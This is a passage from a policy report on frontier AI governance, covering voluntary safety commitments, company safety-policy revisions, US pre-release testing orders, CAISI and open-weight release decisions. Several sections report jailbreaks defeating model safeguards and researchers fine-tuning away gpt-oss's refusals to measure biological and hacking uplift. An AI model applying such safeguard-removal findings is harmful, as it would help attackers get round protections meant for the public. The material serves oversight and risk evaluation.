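Meta's zero has a further complication. The study assessed its flagship model, Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had already published.

None of this shows that a company broke a commitment. Showing that would require contrary evidence, such as a leak or a whistleblower's account, and the study deliberately excluded outside sources. But security concerns only partly justify not disclosing these practices. At least one model developer met each of the three indicators, so a company can apparently confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without helping anyone to defeat it. An auditor with confidential access could check more sensitive details.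 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party assessment of both safety and security practices.

### Ratings from 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

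The table compares overall scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A, with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Risk assessment, the domain closest to misuse testing, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
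| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C when its score fell by 0.03, and the institute had added two indicators and a new panel member since the previous assessment. One of the indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures agreement with a campaign more than safety practice.

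According to the Future of Life Institute, no company tested the flagship model under review with a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. xAI received a failing grade in the current harms domain, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors.

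The index has no figure for spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it. Eighteen months after Wang and colleagues' cut-off date, the public still can't check whether companies are keeping their promise to secure model weights, the commitment that matters most for preventing theft.

### What company safety policies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish their own frontier safety policies. Signatories said they would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of twenty signatories had not published a policy. The promise to publish is unusually easy to check, since a company without a published policy has not kept it.

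Most of the policies use conditional commitments. For instance, a company might commit to adding stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights if a model becomes capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 51%. The paper also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

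These percentages are not comparable with those for the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company had done at least the minimum, while Stelling and colleagues assessed whether its written policy was specific enough to constrain it, since a vague policy is easy to keep.

Companies can also rewrite their policies without any outsider's agreement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists periodic updates among the features the policies share. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. It does publish marked-up copies of most versions. Stelling and colleagues note that without such records, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

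Sometimes the timing of a revision raises suspicion. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic added an exclusion to its security standard just before it had to meet the standard. The post's presumption that Anthropic could not have met the old version is plausible but unproven.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

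Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the biggest revision so far. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. The second was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone. It cited research in which RAND judged that security against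 the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding and grades its own progress toward them. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, though its models at the time did not require that review.

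The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard this as a broken promise, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause pledges.

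Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests is fair, and Stelling and colleagues found poorly defined thresholds throughout the industry. Anthropic's argument about unattainable safeguards is much harder to reconcile with its original policy, under which a lack of adequate safeguards was supposed to trigger a pause. The competitive argument does offer a reason not to pause, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise.

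Anthropic changed its policy before it required a pause, so a checker who compared the company's conduct with the current version would find no breach. Anyone who relies on such a policy should keep a dated copy and record withdrawn promises separately from broken ones.

### Reputation, contracts and later laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that they work indirectly, through a company's reputation, through government purchasing, and by giving legislators something to copy.

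There is some evidence that concern for reputation encourages companies to keep voluntary commitments. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the first companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the September group. However, the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, and the study had no earlier scores for comparison.

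The penalty for backing out also looks small. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge between the two editions of the index, but its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers evidently gave it credit for detail and for its plans for outside review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition discourages spending on safety, because rivals can undercut a company that spends more on it.

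Government purchasing could be a stronger incentive, but only if the government wants companies to keep their restrictions. In the most prominent recent case, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The case for later legislation is the strongest of the three. GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Federal law has moved more slowly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a durable replacement.

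Copying the companies' approach in law also gives companies an incentive to write their rules loosely, because they can be fined for breaking them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. To remove that incentive, legislators would have to put the thresholds and required responses in the statute itself.

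## Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release

Under a voluntary policy, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether its test results are good enough. Government testing adds a second examiner while the developer can still withhold a dangerous model. Government testing has five steps: deciding which models qualify, giving the testers access, running the tests, reporting the results and acting on them.

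The federal government has used three arrangements for testing AI models since 2023. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on their own tests. Executive Order 14409 invites them to submit models for a test of hacking ability. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examines models under agreements with individual developers. The table shows who decides at each step.

| Step | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI agreements |
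|---|---|---|---|
| Which models qualify | The order set compute thresholds, which the Commerce Secretary could change | The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), using a classified benchmark | CAISI and the developer |
| Access for government testers | None required | The developer decides whether to give it, for up to 30 days | The developer decides |
| Testing | The developer | Federal agencies, for hacking only | CAISI, for national-security risks |
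| Reporting | The developer had to report to Commerce | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | CAISI gives the developer feedback and sometimes publishes |
| Decision to release | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### Compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), applied to dual-use foundation models, the same broad class that NIST later used in its misuse guidance. The order gives three examples of dangers that put a model in this class: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if the developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because users can sometimes defeat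 them.

The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defence. Relying on that power, the order told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers on:

- training that was planned or under way, and how the company protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
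- the results of red-team tests, including any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

The reporting duty began at 10^26 operations for most models, but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The lower figure is a thousandth of the general one. By the usual approximation, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens of DNA would pass it:

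6 × (20 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

The order also required reports from owners of very large computing clusters, which it defined as those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. At a more realistic 40% of capacity, it would take about a month.

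In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. They would have covered any qualifying training run or cluster that a company had or planned within six months, and BIS could have sent follow-up questions. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he issued a new order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directing his advisers to review every action taken under the revoked one.

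Biden's order was binding, but it did not require government staff to test models. A company that reported alarming results could still have released its model immediately. The order's main advantage over the current one was that it covered biology as well as hacking.

### Executive Order 14409, section by section

The current order followed a scare about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws, which alarmed officials in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

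The White House abandoned an earlier draft that would have invited companies to give the government 90 days of early access to their models. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the industry worried about product delays and about losing the freedom to share models with allied countries that run their own tests. It also said that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. Some people involved wanted mandatory testing. A source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said Sacks ensured that participation would be voluntary and early access limited to 30 days.

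Section 1 of the final order sets out the policy but creates no duties. It rejects "overly burdensome regulation" while acknowledging that advanced AI raises new national-security concerns.

Section 2 is about defending computer systems. Among other things, it orders a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. It also tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, distinct from CAISI) to help state authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, which can include the most capable hacking models. The aim is for defenders to use such a model to repair their systems before attackers get a similar one.

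Section 3 contains the testing scheme, and gave agencies 60 days to build it.

- Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the benchmark. The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
- Section 3(b) requires a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.
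- Section 3(c) denies that anything in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The executive order's text, as the White House published it, places the 30 days of government access before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which may come much earlier than public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, the government's access could start on 30 January. News and legal summaries often wrongly place the 30 days before public release, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Thirty days is also a maximum, so giving the government access for one afternoon would satisfy the order's wording.

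The order does not specify what should happen after a worrying result. Officials can warn the developer, share what they found and suggest a smaller release, but section 3 gives them no power to delay it. A developer can decline to take part, although that does not exempt its model from the NSA's assessment. Section 4 concerns the prosecution of people who hack with AI. Section 5 states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to challenge the decision.

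### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The administration finished the framework on time but has kept it private. A White House official announced on 3 August that the tests were final but did not explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

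Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework, which policymakers had expected to read. A White House official told the outlet that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited sources who said that only companies in the process would receive details.

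No official list of participants is public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, and Rozen cites a report that Google was also invited. Attending a meeting does not commit a company to submit its next model, so the companies that attended know the terms but have not necessarily accepted them.

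The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know as of 13 October which models the framework covers or whether joining it prevents a company from sharing models with foreign governments.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in late September that the institute would not get access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), summarising a Telegraph report, says the Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release but has since withdrawn the request. For a few weeks, the US government was therefore reducing outside testing of American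 companies' models.

The other development is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
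2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is broader than the order because it mentions biology and chemistry, and its third layer adds an auditor, which the 2023 White House commitments lacked. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular model is safe to release. The accord also creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

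### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI tests for a wider range of dangers than the NSA benchmark does. Under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November, it and its British counterpart published tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) defeated the safeguards in most cases. The public learned about this weakness when the report appeared, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model.

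In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to AI Law Wiki (2026), these agreements allow testing before release, including in classified environments. Classified testing gives the government an advantage over private laboratories because its testers can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

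CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download the model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These results are useful to a company choosing a model, but they came four months after DeepSeek had published the weights, which could no longer be recalled.

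The centre's weaknesses have become more obvious during 2026. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that its head resigned in July. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. If that arrangement lasts, the staff who test models for dangers will answer to the office that most wants American models to reach the market quickly.

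Some work continues through partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). FedScoop abbreviates the centre's name as CAISSI, so its recent work may appear under either spelling.

CAISI also lacks a statutory basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise money for it. Without such a law, a Commerce Secretary can reshape or close the centre, and a developer can refuse to let it test a model. Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department, through the Director of NIST, a consulting role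 in a scheme that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA run.

### A model that is strong in biology and weak in hacking

Suppose an American developer trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer's own tests suggest that the model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, but the model is poor at finding software flaws. Under current federal arrangements, its path to release would be as follows.

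1. Qualification. The developer may ask whether the model is a covered frontier model. The benchmark measures hacking, so the model scores below the threshold and the NSA has no basis for designating it.
2. Access. The order's early-access provision applies only to covered frontier models, so the 30-day period never starts. The developer can still offer the model to CAISI.
3. Testing. If the developer makes that offer, CAISI can test the model's biological abilities, perhaps in a classified setting. Otherwise the only tests are those that the developer runs or pays for.
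4. Reporting. Neither the order nor a CAISI agreement obliges the developer to publish what it found. A company that signed the September accord should report to its own board committee.
5. Action. The developer decides. Officials could object in private, and the Commerce Department might try to restrict foreign access with its export powers, as it did with two Anthropic models in June. That would not protect anyone from a user inside the United States.

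Under Executive Order 14110, the same developer would have had to send its biological test results to the Commerce Department, because the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government would at least have known about the danger before deciding whether to act.

If the abilities were reversed, the NSA could designate the model and, if the developer cooperated, agencies could examine it and help hospitals and banks patch their systems before release. The order's narrow scope makes some sense, because a month's head start gives engineers time to repair software. A month is too short to prepare a population for a new virus, so early access alone would do little about a biological risk. The useful responses would be stronger safeguards, a delay or a decision not to release, and the order provides for none of them.

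The order calls only for a cyber benchmark. Because the framework is secret, officials may have agreed with some companies to test for biological capabilities as well, but nothing in the order's text supports assuming that they did.

### The case for secrecy and voluntary access

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test questions. Once a benchmark is public, its tasks can end up in training data, and a developer can raise a model's score without changing what it can do. Foreign intelligence services could also learn a good deal about what the US knows from a list of the NSA's hardest hacking problems. The argument for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold might aim just below it, but Axios reports that companies want to know early whether a model in development is likely to qualify, and they can hardly plan around a number that officials share at their discretion.

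These arguments do not apply to the testing procedure, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning which companies take part, how long testers have or who receives the results.

The administration defends voluntary access partly on principle. In a social media post that King & Spalding quotes, the White House rejected oversight of models as "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation. Voluntary access also has practical advantages, since testers get better results when a developer's engineers help them and voluntary schemes are quick to set up. The administration completed its framework in about 60 days, while BIS took more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule under the previous order.

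However, the word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on a large American company. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The British episode somewhat supports that description, since developers reportedly held models back after the administration merely asked. A company that sells to the government or has foreign customers has good reasons to keep officials happy. If companies do feel obliged to take part, they carry much of the burden of a licence without the published criteria and appeals that a licensing statute would normally include.

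### The case for mandatory outside testing

Voluntary access is least reliable when testing matters most, because a developer with alarming internal results has the most to lose from an outside evaluation. It also doesn't reach a developer that ignores the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI systems still depend entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given CAISI's work, but readers outside government usually have little other evidence.

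Government testers can make mistakes too. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It also finds no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although that status brings early access to some of the most powerful models available. It proposes two changes:

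- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision.
- NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function each one performs, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The research centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money because their government sponsors restrict outside work. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find a technical flaw in the benchmark, but would find it harder to resist a decision the department had made for political reasons. The proposal would improve the tests, but participation would remain voluntary, so developers could still decline to take part.

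Requiring developers to participate would take legislation, which some lawmakers want. A law could make developers above some threshold hand over a model for testing. The tasks could stay classified, but the government would have to publish that a test took place and who conducted it. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but could no longer avoid the test or choose the tester. For the model in the example, this would help only if the law named biology as well as hacking and sent the model to testers who could assess it.

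## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

Even if Congress required outside testing, the developer would still choose how to release the model. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer recall the model or see how people use it.

Users can also train away the model's refusals. OpenAI's researchers did this with one of the company's open-weight models before its release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported that the retrained version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

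Some models comply with harmful requests without any retraining. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not block requests for help with hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What people gain from open weights

Open weights let people use AI without sending their data to an AI company. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep its patient records there.

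Published weights also make users less dependent on a few suppliers. After the Commerce Department's June directive on foreign access, Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality and disabled two models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A business running a downloaded model would not have lost access to it.

Competition from open models brings prices down. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model performs nearly as well as the best closed one at 60% of the price. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance cited lower costs in its December appeal. Mozilla also describes projects that a large AI company would be unlikely to take on, such as speech models for Māori and a tool that lets East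 African farmers diagnose a diseased cassava leaf without a phone signal.

Researchers can look inside an open-weight model, alter it and repeat one another's experiments. But none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data, so outsiders can study what these models do more easily than why they do it.

Finally, security teams can use open models to find flaws in their own software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot makes this argument for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and points to old code that rarely gets a security review. The argument is fair, but an attacker with the same model needs only one flaw that defenders have not yet fixed.

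### Testing gpt-oss without its safeguards

A developer should first find out what its model can do without safeguards, since attackers can remove them. It can then compare the result with what people already have, choose a form of release and record its reasons. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, shows the first two steps in unusual detail.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking. They set the limit in advance at the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed its closed model o3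 below High, so o3 served as a reference point. In biology, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on biological threats | Below | About level |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
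| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Below | Clearly above all three |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Below | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

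Retraining raised scores most on the written answers. The released model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the retrained one beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Retraining barely improved its hacking ability.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group used these results to conclude that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests, and it published the weights.

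The biology comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss led, because the researchers did not retrain the other open models. The hacking comparison used only o3 as a reference point, so it could not show whether gpt-oss was ahead of other open models. Scores that CAISI later published suggest it was ahead of at least one, DeepSeek R1-0528, which was already available when gpt-oss came out. Gpt-oss scored 49.5% to DeepSeek's 35.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 42.2% to 36.0% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications. This lead does not make the release a mistake, given how badly the model did on simulated networks, but OpenAI looked less closely at what the release would add in hacking than in biology.

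The results also depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before that, but someone searching public code for flaws could keep trying.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

NIST's draft guidance on misuse counts only a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. A developer's estimate of this risk can vary greatly depending on which tools it treats as already available.

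How much capability Kimi K3 added depends on which models it is compared with. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model, according to Forkast. The leading American models, which are closed, averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports. K3 therefore raised the best open-weight score by a third but added nothing compared with the closed models.

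When a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, other open models are usually a fairer comparison than closed ones, because providers host closed models with safeguards. Moonshot nevertheless used closed models to justify releasing K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It says that open weights should not extend the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Although people also get round the safeguards on hosted models, the provider can fix a weakness once it finds one, which a developer can't do for copies that people have already downloaded.

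Recent open models also illustrate the weakness in NIST's draft, that total danger can grow even when a release adds little. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. By this measure, K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download, yet the hacking ability of freely available models had more than doubled within a few months. Wallace and colleagues also warn about this pattern. A developer therefore needs a fixed ceiling as well as a comparison with existing models.

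### Choosing a form of release and recording the reasons

With both results in hand, a developer can choose between full, staged and restricted release.

- Full release puts the weights online for anyone. It suits a model that stays well below the ceiling after retraining and adds little to what other open models can do.
- Staged release offers the model as a hosted service first and publishes the weights later. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days may be enough to see how early users try to misuse a model, but it is too short for a laboratory study with novices. A developer could instead wait until outside testers have finished, or until software companies have patched the flaws that the model can find.
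- Restricted release gives the weights only to approved users, such as university laboratories. Everyone else uses a hosted version or nothing. This preserves much of the research value, but most businesses lose the privacy and independence that open weights offer, and any approved user could leak a copy.

A written record lets outsiders judge the decision later and gives the developer something to compare its next model against. A short record for gpt-oss-120b might look like this.

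| Entry | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Skilled, with millions of dollars for computing, but unable to build a comparable model |
| Ceiling | OpenAI's High level in biology and hacking |
| Result without safeguards | Below High in both |
| Comparison | o3 and three open models in biology, only o3 in hacking |
| Not tested | More elaborate tools for the model, or further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out |
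| Decision | Full release |
| Next time | A model that reaches High would probably need new kinds of safeguard |

An agency could ask for a page like this without restricting any release. No federal rule requires one.

### Whether filtering the training data helps

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the abilities they block. Some developers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data.

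OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini from which they had removed the refusals. o4-mini is a closed model with similar general abilities, and its biology data had not been halved. They expected it to do better on biology, but gpt-oss did about as well, so halving the data apparently removed very little ability. The two models may have differed in other ways, though, which makes this weaker evidence than a comparison of otherwise identical models.

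In a cleaner experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. The models trained without it performed normally on unrelated tasks and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards developers add after training can withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

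Moonshot reported a similar comparison of hacking ability for a far larger model, K3.1 Pro. It traced the model's ability to exploit software flaws to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. According to Maier, it then gave each version up to three attempts at exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

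Filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's ability only modestly. Its failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model can still do most of the tasks. A more favourable reading is that filtering moved the model from about five points above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to about five points below it, so Moonshot avoided setting a new high for open models. These are Moonshot's own figures from a private test. They cover the model as released and don't measure how much ability an attacker could restore with further training.

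Thorough filtering of training data is more promising against biological misuse than against hacking, although the best evidence for it comes from small models. A model needs specialised facts to help someone with a pathogen, and a developer can leave many of them out of the training data. Hacking relies on the same skills as programming, which no developer wants to remove.

### How far open models trail closed ones

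The further open models lag behind closed ones, the more time there is to prepare before a dangerous ability appears in open models. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, calls this preparation time the "policymaking runway".

The latest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that reached the same score on a general index and counts the days since then. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

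The 93-day gap depends partly on when it was measured. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The 64-day figure is more useful for planning because it measures the time between the closed model's release and the release of its open equivalent. The White House took almost that long to write its voluntary testing framework.

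Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the closed models. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in July at four to seven months. Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete.

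These figures compare models that the public can use. Companies develop and test stronger models in private, so the leading laboratories' real lead is probably longer.

### Federal policy on open release

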